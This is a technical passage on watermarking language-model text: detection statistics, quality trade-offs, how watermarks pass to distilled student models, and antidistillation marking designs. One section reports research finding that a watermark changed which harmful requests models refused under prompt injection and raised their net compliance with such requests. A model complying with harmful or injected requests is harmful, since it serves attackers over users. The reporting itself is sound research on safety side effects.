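The detector cannot determine which key the program used for a token, so it computes a score for each key and averages the two, weighted by how often the program uses each key. For example, if the program uses the first key 90% of the time and the second 10%, and the keys give a token the numbers 0.8 and 0.3, the two scores are 1.61 and 0.36, and the combined score is 0.9 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 0.36 ≈ 1.48.

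It then weights each token by its entropy, H:

w = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min),

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values in the text. A nearly certain token therefore counts a tenth as much as the most open choice. A small auxiliary model can estimate the entropies. In one of Meta's tests this weighting improved the median p-value from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁷, and using the full 27-billion-parameter model for the estimate improved it to 6 × 10⁻⁹. The team also ran the detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found no more false positives than the p-values predicted.

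Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal is easier to detect than SynthID-Text at every level of output variety they tried. TextSeal is their own method, but they tested both with the same model, sampling settings and window length. They also found that the watermark carries over to a student model trained on the watermarked text.

### Window length

A short window of preceding tokens recurs often, and the key favours the same next tokens each time. This can produce repetitive text and gives an outsider more chances to work out the pattern. A long window makes repetition rarer and the pattern harder to find, but it makes the mark more fragile, because changing one token spoils the evidence at that position and at every later position whose window includes it. If an editor changes a tenth of the tokens at random, about 81 per cent of positions remain intact with a one-token window and 59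 per cent with a four-token window.

Some designers use one green list for the whole text, with no window. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe this as giving up some secrecy for better resistance to editing. Meta used windows of three tokens in its experiments and reports that repeats are rare at that length. Longer windows also make the preferences harder for a student to learn, as with the 2011 watermark and CATER.

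### Strength

The parameter δ sets the strength of the green-list watermark, while SynthID-Text's strength depends mainly on the number of rounds. Gumbel-max has no such setting, and its signal depends on the model's entropy. Raising the sampling temperature makes the token probabilities more even, which increases this entropy. At a temperature of zero, the program always chooses the most probable token, so there is no random choice for a distortion-free watermark to influence.

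A stronger watermark needs less text for detection, but it can make answers less accurate. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 questions, each with a paragraph that contained the answer. They adjusted every watermark to the same detection rates, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. They counted the answers that changed from right to wrong and subtracted those that changed from wrong to right.

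| Net loss of correct answers (percentage points) | 50% detection rate | 90% detection rate | 98% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| Green list, low-entropy tokens unmarked | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The green list's losses are expected from its mathematics. The smaller losses for the other two are harder to explain, because a distortion-free watermark should correct as many answers as it spoils when averaged over keys. Chance is unlikely to explain them, since Gumbel-max lost 3.6 to 4.1 points on all three models at the 90 per cent detection rate. The cause may be the particular keys used or the way the team adjusted each method to reach a set detection rate. The results still favour the distortion-free designs by a wide margin.

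### One key or several

TextSeal's α sets the balance between variety and detection. At α = 0 the program uses only one key, which gives the strongest signal and no variety. At α = 0.5 it uses both keys equally, which gives the most varied answers and the weakest signal. An ordinary user will hardly notice the lost variety, but it matters more to developers who generate many answers to one question and keep the best. Sander and colleagues add that reinforcement learning has already made the answers of modern reasoning models less varied, which limits how much variety a watermark can remove.

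A provider could also give every customer a different key. The key that matched a competitor's model would identify the account that obtained the text. But each key would mark only a small part of the training data, and a provider that tried 1,000 keys would need a p-value 1,000 times smaller to keep the same overall false positive rate. Separate keys would also make text traceable to individual customers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that neither Claude's watermark nor its key contains information about the user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can check this, because text marked with a shared key looks the same as text marked with a customer's own key.

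### When to leave tokens unmarked

The simplest case for skipping the watermark is when a window repeats within the same answer. The program can keep a list of past windows and sample normally when one recurs, which prevents loops and barely weakens detection. TextSeal can switch to its second key on the first repeat and skip the watermark only on the next.

Leaving low-entropy tokens unwatermarked is meant to protect text that must be exact. With a green list, it restores most of the correctness that computer code loses when every token is watermarked. In Ye and colleagues' tests, however, it did not help with facts. At equal detection rates, selective watermarking lost slightly more correct answers than watermarking every token, perhaps because it needed a stronger watermark on the tokens it did mark.

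Ye and colleagues had more success when they left tokens unmarked if they matched a name, date, number or identifier in the supplied paragraph. At the 90 per cent detection rate, this reduced the green list's loss from 12.9 points to 2.4. They attribute the remaining loss to the watermark's effect on earlier words. In their example, the watermark changes "meeting" to "session", the model then pays less attention to the supplied paragraph, and "May 12" becomes "May 21". Increasing the model's attention to the relevant passage reduced the loss further, to 0.9 points.

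A student model also can't learn anything about the key from skipped tokens. TextSeal avoids this problem by marking every token and using entropy to give the uninformative ones less weight in the detection test.

### Evidence on quality

Google ran the largest test of how a watermark affects quality. It served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and ordinary answers to others, and compared how often each group clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. However, Google was testing its own watermark and published only totals. Thumbs-up rates are also an imprecise measure of quality, since a reader may approve of a fluent answer that contains a wrong date.

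Meta had three annotators compare each of 6,000 pairs of answers in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, without knowing which answer had the watermark. They preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the ordinary one in 620, and had no clear preference in the other 4,737. These results ruled out an overall difference of 5 percentage points, though the Arabic results alone narrowly failed to do so.

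Meta also ran 12 benchmarks in mathematics, code, general knowledge and common sense. At a temperature of 0.6, average accuracy was 70.6 per cent both with and without the watermark. At a temperature of 1, it was 69.1 per cent with the watermark and 69.3 per cent without. The largest consistent loss was on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the watermarked model solved six fewer problems at each temperature. Its score fell from 97.0 to 93.3 per cent at the lower temperature and from 98.2 to 94.5 per cent at the higher. The team traced the failures to a missing line that imports a standard component, and says that changing the random seed or the key can move benchmark scores by similar amounts.

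Nemecek and colleagues used such a change of seed as their control. For each of 500 prompts, they had two open models generate two ordinary answers with different seeds and one watermarked with SynthID-Text. The watermark altered the prose no more than a new seed did. On coding problems, one model did equally well with the watermark, but the other solved 60.7 per cent instead of 63.8, and changing the seed caused no comparable drop. Together with Meta's result, this suggests that even a distortion-free watermark may lower some models' scores on programming tasks by a few points.

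### Effects on safety behaviour

In September 2026 Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published research on SynthID-Text. *The Provenance Tax* reports that the watermark changed which harmful requests models refused, particularly under prompt injection, in which someone plants text to override a model's instructions. The watermark also changed which software tools the models called and what information they passed to those tools. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, reports that six of seven models scored lower on a standard test of tool use.

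The most detailed figures come from a second-hand account, Blanco's *Watermarking IA* (2026). For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, watermarked and unwatermarked runs differed on 6.0 per cent of harmful requests under normal conditions and on 23.5 per cent under prompt injection. Compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points net.

Disagreement between two runs is weak evidence on its own, because two unmarked runs with different seeds would also disagree. Lasso used the same seed for both runs in each pair, but the watermark changes how the program uses the random numbers, so the runs can still differ by chance. The net increase is more worrying, although 12.5 points was the largest shift and Lasso reports that the effect depends on the model and the key.

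A distortion-free watermark could plausibly have such an effect through the first word of an answer, which often determines whether the answer is a refusal. In a chat service, the window before that word may be the same in every conversation, because it contains the standard marker that opens the model's turn. A single key would then favour the same first words every time. The distortion-free guarantee does not rule this out, because it applies to the average over all keys and a service may use only one. If this explanation is right, a provider could reduce the risk by running its safety tests with several keys before choosing one.

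### Watermarks in service

Google announced in May 2024 that SynthID would watermark Gemini's text in the Gemini app and on the web, according to Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024). Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a version of SynthID-Text, which covers Claude models launched from 2 August. By November, Anthropic had also added it to several older models, including Fable 5.

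Both companies introduced their watermarks to identify AI-generated text, and Anthropic did so to comply with the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to mark generated content in a machine-detectable form. About 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to do this. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it, partly because even a low false positive rate would flag a lot of unwatermarked text.

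Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it cannot reliably limit marking to Europe. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the watermark also covers the programming interface and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This coverage matters for distillation because a competitor that wants millions of answers will collect them automatically. The coverage has at least one gap, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably mark its text when a customer changes the temperature or either of two related sampling settings.

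Claude's watermark cannot help settle the accusations that Anthropic and the White House made between February and July 2026, because any Claude text collected by then predates it. It also came too late to be the watermark that Bessent mentioned in July.

Anthropic has not published the number of rounds, the window length or the rule for leaving tokens unmarked, so outsiders cannot calculate how strong the signal is. Tests of the open-source version by Nemecek and colleagues give a rough idea. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector identified 39 per cent of marked 200-token prose passages and 56 to 59 per cent of 400-token ones. Given one marked and one unmarked sample of code, it would correctly identify the marked one about 56 per cent of the time, which is little better than guessing.

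Code leaves little room for a watermark because most of its tokens have to be exact and many code samples are short. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the mark than other text, although comments and arbitrary names can still carry some. In February, Anthropic accused developers of trying to copy abilities that included coding through distillation. A model owner looking for traces of such distillation will probably have to rely on the explanations and reasoning around the code.

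## How a student model comes to carry the watermark

A student model picks up the watermark because it is trained to imitate the teacher's word choices, which are biased in the same way whenever the same few tokens come before them. This training doesn't use the watermark's key, and the student's developer may not know that one exists.

### A phrase that recurs

Suppose that, without a watermark, the teacher continues "a wide" with "range" half the time and "variety" the other half. The owner uses a green list with δ = 2 and a window of two tokens. After "a wide", the key puts "range" on the list but not "variety", so the teacher writes "range" with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent. Because the list depends only on the key and the window, the teacher favours "range" after "a wide" whether it is writing an essay about birds or an answer about tax, as long as the owner keeps the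 same key.

If the phrase "a wide" appears a thousand times in the student's training data, "range" follows it about 880 times. A student that gives each of the two words a probability of 50 per cent has an average penalty of 0.69 at these positions. The penalty falls to its minimum of 0.37 when the student gives "range" 88 per cent, so training moves the student towards that figure, though a short training run may move it only part of the way. The trained student then favours "range" after "a wide", even though it has no key and samples its tokens in the ordinary way.

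This habit alone proves nothing, since many writers prefer "range". However, the key sets a separate preference after each window, and the owner's test combines evidence from thousands of them. An unrelated model's word choices match the key's preferences about as often as chance predicts, while a student's match slightly more often.

The student has to learn these preferences separately for each window, since knowing the preference after "a wide" doesn't help predict the one after "a broad". Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a student's choices carry the mark strongly after windows that were common in its training text and hardly at all after rare ones.

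Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found the same dependence across languages in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They trained a student on watermarked English text, then had it continue Wikipedia articles in several languages and scored 250,000 tokens in each. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, about 10⁻⁸ in French and only about 10⁻² in Catalan. A student writing Catalan rarely produces the token sequences it was trained on in English, so what it learned from them rarely affects its output.

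### Why a distortion-free watermark still biases the student

A distortion-free watermark preserves each token's original probability only on average over all possible keys. A student model trains on text generated under just one key or a few, so it can still learn the watermark.

With Gumbel-max, the key might give "range" the number 0.3 and "variety" the number 0.7 after "a wide". If the two words are equally likely, the program always writes "variety". It still does so when the surrounding text makes "range" more likely, until the probability of "range" passes about 77 per cent. Averaged over all possible keys, two equally likely words appear equally often, because half the keys favour "range". But the provider's key favours "variety", so the student sees "variety" every time the words are equally likely, a stronger bias than the green list's 88 per cent.

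Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*. A key collision occurs when the same secret key is used with the same window again. The paper distinguishes watermarks that preserve the probabilities of a single text from watermarks that preserve the joint probabilities of many texts. In the example, an unmarked answer that contains "a wide" continues with "range" half the time, so two such answers both do so a quarter of the time. Under Gumbel-max with a shared key, each answer still continues with "range" half the time, averaged over keys, but the two always agree, so both do so half the time.

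A student trains on many thousands of answers, so what it learns depends on their joint probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that, once keys collide, a watermark that preserved these probabilities would have no strength. Collisions are unavoidable because the number of windows is limited, and an owner who kept adding secret keys would have to try them all in every test. Any watermark of this kind that the owner can detect must therefore change the joint probabilities, which gives a student something to learn.

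### Longer windows

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 possible one-token windows and about a billion two-token windows. In a training set of 16 million tokens, a one-token window appears 500 times on average, while most two-token windows never appear. In real text, some windows, such as "of the", are far more common than others, but each added token still splits the training examples among more windows.

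Sander, Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect with a training set of about that size. They used Llama 2 to generate watermarked continuations of English Wikipedia articles and trained the original Llama on them. They then scored 30,000 tokens of the student's output and, for comparison, single 100-token passages from the teacher.

| Average log₁₀ of the p-value | 1-token window | 2-token window | 4-token window |
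|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, teacher's passages | −8.6 | −6.4 | −6.7 |
| Green list, student's writing | −43.7 | −10.2 | −1.4 |
| Gumbel-max, teacher's passages | −7.7 | −7.6 | −7.1 |
| Gumbel-max, student's writing | −47.2 | −18.4 | −2.8 |

A longer window barely changed the watermark in the teacher's text but nearly erased it from the student's. With the green list and a four-token window, the student's average corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence of a watermark. The team explains that each window appears less often in the training data, so the student memorises its preference less firmly, and that fewer of the windows the student later produces were in that data.

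Other results with three-token windows seem to conflict. Pan and colleagues could not detect either the green list or SynthID-Text in a million tokens of a student's writing. In the TextSeal experiments, Sander and colleagues detected TextSeal, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text in students trained on a teacher's reasoning traces. The two studies used different training texts and different tests. Sander and colleagues had the students' weights and could run the students on text full of the teacher's windows, while Pan and colleagues had only the windows the student happened to produce. A long window can thus leave a trace that is too sparse to detect in the student's ordinary writing.

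The strength of the trace also depends on how the developer trains the model. In another experiment by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) strengthened the evidence, lowering the open-weight p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Training only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, weakened the evidence, with a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. Going over the same data two, three or four times made almost no difference. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) gives the general rule that the more closely a model fits the marked text, the more of the token-level bias it memorises.

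### An early controlled study

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately tried to teach student models a watermark. They hoped developers could build a watermark into the weights of an open model, because users control the sampling program and can leave out a watermark that is applied during sampling. Their teacher was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the student began as an exact copy of the teacher, so the watermark was almost the only thing it had to learn.

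"On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models" describes two ways of training a student. In logit-based training, the student read ordinary web text and learned to match the probabilities the watermarked teacher would have given at every position, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. This requires the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary. In sampling-based training, the teacher wrote 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens, and the student trained on the text alone, as a competitor's model would. Each method used about 164 million tokens.

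The team then had each student write 5,000 passages of 200 tokens and took the median p-value. An unmarked model scores about 0.5.

| Watermark | Window | Teacher | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | none | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 1 token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2 tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
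| Gumbel-max | 2 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max | 3 tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With no window, the student had only one list of favoured words to learn, and it reproduced the watermark as strongly as the teacher. With a two-token window, the students learned Gumbel-max far better than the green list, which is consistent with Gumbel-max making more one-sided choices. Halving the green list's strength to δ = 1 also made it harder to learn, and with a one-token window the p-value for the student trained on text rose to 0.02.

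The p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ probably overstates how well that student learned the watermark. Gumbel-max with a short window makes text repetitive, and about a third of the three-token sequences in this student's passages were repeats, compared with 3 per cent for an unmarked model. Gu and colleagues' score counts every token, including repeats. The student trained on probabilities repeated itself much less and still had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹², so repetition cannot explain the whole effect.

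The study also included a watermark that takes its random numbers from a fixed secret sequence, with one entry for each position in the text, rather than from a window of preceding words. The watermark can start at different points in the sequence, and students trained on the teacher's text learned it even when the teacher used 256 starting points. A student can therefore learn a pattern tied to position as well as one tied to the preceding words.

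A student that starts as a copy of its teacher is an unusually easy case, so the team repeated the text-based experiments with Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model from another family that divides words into tokens differently. The pattern was the same, with p-values of 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the green list with a one-token window and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Gumbel-max with a two-token window. The watermark can therefore pass between models with different vocabularies.

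Lowering the sampling temperature made the students' watermarks easier to detect. With the one-token green list, the p-value for the student trained on text fell from about 10⁻⁶ at a temperature of 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁹ at zero. A teacher's distortion-free watermark disappears at zero, but the student's remains because it is part of the probabilities the student has learned. For example, a student that gives "range" a 60 per cent probability will choose it about 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and always at zero.

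### How much text, and how many keys

When Gu and colleagues increased the number of training tokens from 5 million to 164 million, the watermark grew steadily stronger without levelling off. It was faintly present even at 5 million tokens. For the green list with a two-token window, training five times as long on more data lowered the p-value from 0.1 to 0.012 for the student trained on probabilities. Students can therefore learn watermarks with the longer windows in the table, but slowly.

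Lambert's estimate for the MiniMax and Moonshot traffic, 150 to 400 billion tokens, is roughly 900 to 2,400 times the 164 million tokens used in the main experiments. From that much text, a student could learn which tokens the watermark favours for windows that rarely appeared in those experiments. How much it would learn depends on how much of the text the developer keeps and what else goes into the training.

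A student model learns a watermark less strongly when its training text mixes keys. Gu and colleagues marked half of the training passages with one key and half with another. If the first key favours "range" after "a wide" and the second favours "variety", the two preferences cancel out, and the student learns a clear preference only in windows where the keys agree. For the green list with a one-token window, the p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ with a single key to 0.01 for one of the two keys and 0.03 for the other. For Gumbel-max with a two-token window, it rose from 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 0.003 and 0.004, so the students had still learned a little of both keys. TextSeal's usual split should weaken the watermark much less, because it still uses the main key for about nine tokens in ten.

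Later training on ordinary text removed the mark. For each watermark, the team took a student trained on probabilities and trained it for up to 2,500 more steps on unmarked web text, about 41 million tokens or a quarter of the original amount. Ordinary text contains "range" and "variety" in their natural proportions, so training on it can undo the preference the student learned earlier. The team looked for the mark only in single 200-token passages, so a test on much more text might still have found a fainter trace.

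### A direction in the weights

The evidence so far concerns the words a student produces, but Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, looked at what happens to the student's weights. A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so they can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Training moves the point, and the difference between the weights before and after training has a length and a direction.

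The team, from Meta's FAIR laboratory, trained the same base model twice, once on marked reasoning traces and once on unmarked traces from the same teacher. The problems and the training recipe were the same. Let m be the change in the weights after training on marked traces and c the change after training on unmarked ones. Both students learned to solve the problems, so the team treated c as the direction of the task and removed it from m:

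r = m − [(m · c) / (c · c)] c.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose a model had only two weights, and clean training changed them by (4, 0) and marked training by (3.8, 0.5). The part of the marked change along the clean one is (3.8, 0), which leaves r = (0, 0.5). The team calls the direction of r the watermark direction.

They then shifted the marked student's weights by various distances along each of the two directions, without further training, and ran an open-weight test for the watermark at every point. A small shift along the watermark direction made the signal collapse, but the signal survived much larger shifts along the task direction. The team pictures the student as sitting in a basin that is narrow along the watermark direction and wide along the task direction, and expects ordinary later training to move it mostly along the task direction.

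The map shows that the mark was far more sensitive to one direction than to the other, but the evidence is from one student trained under one key. The map covers only those two directions, so it doesn't show how the mark would respond to a shift in a random direction. The right angle between the watermark direction and the task direction follows from the method, since subtracting the part they share guarantees it.

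Chang and colleagues overstate their result when they describe r as the part of the change "that only the watermark can explain". The marked and unmarked teachers wrote different solutions to the same problems, and the student learned from those differences too. Two students trained on separate sets of unmarked solutions would also end up with slightly different weights, so the same subtraction would leave a remainder. The collapse of the signal shows that r contains something the watermark signal depends on, but r could also contain other differences.

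A map made with one key also can't show that a different key would produce a different direction. The detector that the team built on this idea is better evidence, because it can often pick out the real key from among decoys using a student's text. It is still only indirect evidence about the geometry of the student's weights, since the detector doesn't use them.

The students' performance is firmer evidence that the mark and the task are separate, because learning the watermark doesn't seem to interfere with learning the task. In the TextSeal experiments, Sander and colleagues trained students only on problems that the base model had failed to solve. All of them improved by 10 to 15 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and those trained on marked traces did about as well as those trained on unmarked ones. Chang and colleagues likewise found that the average performance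 of 100 marked students matched that of an unmarked one.

The watermark direction could plausibly be the combined effect of the word preferences a student learns, without a second mechanism, although this goes beyond what the map shows. Each small preference, such as "range" after "a wide", slightly changes some of the student's weights. Thousands of these changes add up to one overall shift, and a different key would have set different preferences and so produced a different shift.

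Chang and colleagues' claim that the mark persists in the weights is less well supported. They report that some students still tested positive after further training on clean data, even when the mark had faded from their output, and they conclude that these students never left the basin. But the test used the same traces the students had originally trained on. In their appendix, they say the result shows that the students still have those traces memorised, "not that the watermark survives in the weights".

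## Making the mark easier for a student to learn

Researchers designed the green list, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text to identify a single text, often only a few hundred tokens long. An owner who tests a model can collect thousands of answers and add up the evidence, so each answer can carry much less of it. With a green list that covers a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the number of tokens needed for a given z-score is

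T = z²γ(1 − γ) / ε²,

where ε is the excess share of green tokens. For z = 4 and γ = 0.25, an excess of 10 percentage points takes 300 tokens to detect. An excess of 1 point takes 30,000, or 150 answers of 200 tokens, which is still a cheap test. A mark meant for models can therefore disturb each answer less than one meant for texts, but it has to survive training. Four designs published in 2026 start from that requirement.

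### Choosing tokens with a stand-in student

An ordinary green list raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including tokens that hardly fit the sentence. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, favour the green tokens that a student is most likely to absorb. The owner doesn't have the competitor's model, so a small stand-in, the proxy, takes its place. At each step, the program

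1. builds the green list from the key and the window;
2. runs the proxy on the same text to get its probability q for every token;
3. adds up the proxy's probabilities for the green tokens, which gives L; and
4. adds λq(1 − L) to the teacher's score for each green token and subtracts λqL from the score of every other token, where λ sets the strength.

The rule is based on how much one training step on a given token would raise the proxy's total probability for green tokens. To a first approximation, this increase is the inner product of two gradients, which are lists of how sensitive a quantity is to each weight. Calculating it for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so Xu and colleagues assume that the scores of different tokens are equally sensitive to the weights and depend on them in perpendicular directions. This assumption is exactly true if only the proxy's last layer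 can change, and it reduces the calculation to step 4.

In the soup example, suppose that the proxy agrees with the teacher, "hot" is green, "salty" is not, and L is 0.40. At λ = 140, a strength the team used, "hot" gains 29 and "salty" loses 22, so the program writes "hot" almost every time. Suppose instead that the right token is not green and has a probability of 0.999. The new rule raises the chance of a wrong token only from 0.1 to about 0.13 per cent, whereas an ordinary green list with δ = 6, which the team used for comparison, could raise it to 29 per cent. The new rule therefore has nearly all of its effect where several tokens are plausible. There, the student sees very one-sided examples and the text suffers least.

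The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, to solve 7,473 GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5-3B was the proxy, and the students were either the same model or Llama-3.2-3B. Both kinds of mark had a two-token window and a green list covering half the vocabulary. For the test, the owner takes n contexts that end in different windows and averages the probability that the student gives to green tokens, or counts sampled green tokens if only answers are available. If the result is g, the p-value is at most

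exp(−2n(g − ½)²).

This bound is cautious. For 5,150 green tokens out of 10,000 it gives 0.011, whereas the coin-tossing calculation gave 0.0014.

At equal teacher accuracy, the proxy lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. The team also trained 100 students on each kind of marked text and 100 on unmarked text. In the hardest condition, the student was a Llama model, and the test used only sampled tokens and contexts from outside the student's training texts. The test identified 55 per cent of the students trained on text marked with the proxy's help and 24 per cent of those trained on text marked with the ordinary list, at thresholds that no student trained on unmarked text crossed. With only 100 students trained on unmarked text, a false positive rate of up to 3 per cent could easily have gone undetected.

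At the settings that produced those detection rates, the teacher solved 67 per cent of the problems with the new mark and 66 per cent with the ordinary one, compared with about 80 per cent at weaker settings of either. Providers are unlikely to accept such a loss for all their customers. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the traffic that looks like distillation, so a student may train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. In their tests on such mixtures, both marks became harder to detect as the marked share fell, but the new one remained easier to detect than the ordinary one until both were faint.

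The method also did better than the ordinary list on dialogue and programming tasks. It had no advantage in some tests on the student's exact training texts, including the mathematics tests where the student differed from the proxy. It therefore helps most when the owner doesn't know which answers the competitor kept.

### Marking only near-ties

Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, also concentrate the bias on plausible tokens, but they do so to help the owner of an open model recognise it if someone later sells access to it under another name. Before release, the owner trains the model to match a green-list version of itself on French text and to behave normally on other text. To test a service, the owner asks it questions in French.

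An earlier version of this method favoured every green token with δ = 4, and its designers reported little harm. When Hwang and colleagues repeated it with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64 to 61 per cent, but the perplexity of the model's French stories rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The designers had missed this partly because the figure they labelled perplexity was actually average entropy.

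The near-tie restriction adds δ only to green tokens whose raw score is within τ of the highest score. The gap between two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, so with τ = 0.5 a token must be at least 61 per cent as probable as the leading one. After "The soup was too", "hot" at 0.35 is close enough to "salty" at 0.40, but "thin" at 0.10 is not. The team sets τ to a percentile of the gap between the two highest scores at each position in the training text. At the 30th percentile, the two leading tokens are within τ of each other at 30 per cent of positions.

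Their argument for this choice is short. Let G be the total probability of all green tokens and m the total for those that receive the bias. After the bias, the green tokens have a total probability of

[G + (e^δ − 1)m] / [1 + (e^δ − 1)m].

This and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unmarked model both depend on m, but not on which tokens make it up. Two sets with the same m supply equal evidence, so the owner may as well choose the more plausible one. The team checked this by biasing random green tokens with the same total probability. With the random tokens, perplexity rose by 11 per cent at the 30th percentile and 25 per cent at the 50th, compared with 2 and 4 per cent for near-ties.

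The detection scores below come from 1,000 French questions with answers of up to 200 tokens. The team counted a z-score above 4 as a detection. For the near-tie marks, the owner runs the original model over the answers and scores only the positions where its two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity relative to unmarked model | Quality score from GPT-5 (out of 10) | z-score | z-score after more training on French chats |
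|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 1.00 | 7.5 | – | – |
| Green list, δ = 4 | 6.09 | 3.5 | 102 | 10.7 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2.16 | 6.4 | 31 | 8.1 |
| Near-ties, 30th percentile, δ = 4 | 1.02 | 7.4 | 17 | 5.4 |
| Near-ties, 50th percentile, δ = 4 | 1.04 | 7.4 | 32 | 10.1 |

Pooling more output also helped. The 30th-percentile mark was below the threshold with only 256 tokens but crossed it as the team added text. The trade-off also improved on the other three models, though by less on Gemma-2-9B, where perplexity rose by 12 per cent with near-ties and by 156 per cent with the full green list at δ = 4.

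These figures don't predict what would happen in distillation, because Hwang and colleagues' student begins as a copy of the teacher, sees the teacher's full probabilities and trains on text that the owner selected. A competitor's student has none of these advantages. The reasoning about pooling and placement still applies, because it depends only on the teacher's text and the test. A provider could apply the near-tie rule to the answers it sells, but a student would then have to learn a sparser mark from text alone. The team's one-token window would help, since students learn short windows most easily.

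### Planting a statement in the reasoning

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark that the teacher's owner can check with a few prompts. After the teacher solves a problem, a second model rewrites the reasoning trace. It keeps the steps and the answer but inserts an arbitrary statement, such as "x137 = 666", at an inconspicuous place. Only one trace in ten contains the statement. To test a suspected model, the owner prompts it with "x137 =" and looks for "666".

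The team used the same DeepSeek teacher as Xu and colleagues, with gpt-oss-120b as the rewriting model. They trained three students on GSM8K solutions and, for each student, ran 100 trials with 5 queries and 100 with 20. VIA, an earlier method, also plants a statement but surrounds it with newly written connecting text instead of rewriting the trace.

| Detection rate with 5 / 20 queries (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
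|---|---|---|---|
| Statement planted by rewriting | 100 / 100 | 55 / 99 | 98 / 100 |
| Statement planted by VIA | 77 / 100 | 27 / 52 | 84 / 100 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 88 |

The false alarm rate in these comparisons never exceeded 2 per cent. It was measured by repeatedly querying students without the mark, so it is weak evidence of how often other models that never learned the mark would complete the statement correctly. A number as familiar as 666 is also a fairly likely guess, and a long random string would be safer. Two statements that sounded more natural worked in nearly every setting. One of them taught the student to answer "Yes" when asked whether it had been distilled from watermarked outputs, but a model that had not been distilled from them might also answer "Yes".

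The green list did poorly partly because the test used only twenty answers, far less text than an owner would normally pool. The comparison shows that a planted statement needs few queries, but not how well the green list would do with thousands. The quality comparison is also doubtful. Ma and colleagues report that the green list cut the teacher's accuracy from 89 to 71 per cent at δ = 2, whereas Xu and colleagues kept the same teacher near 80 per cent even at δ = 5, though on different GSM8K problems and with a longer window.

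With planted statements, the teacher's accuracy rose to 91 per cent, probably because the much larger rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A provider whose teacher is already its best model can't count on this gain, and has to pay for the rewriting. Ma and colleagues worked mainly with students trained to imitate the traces, and left most other kinds of distillation to future work. The mark remained detectable when the distiller paraphrased the traces or deleted the tokens around every equals sign before training, but the team assumed that the distiller copies one teacher and doesn't know the statement. The statement is harder to keep secret than a key, because any customer who receives a marked trace can read it.

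A habit can serve the same purpose as a statement. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to end its answers with a follow-up question, and students from three model families did so at 45 to 89 per cent of the teacher's rate. The study used students without chat training because many chat models might already have a similar habit. This would also be a problem when testing a real suspect.

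### Marking scores instead of text

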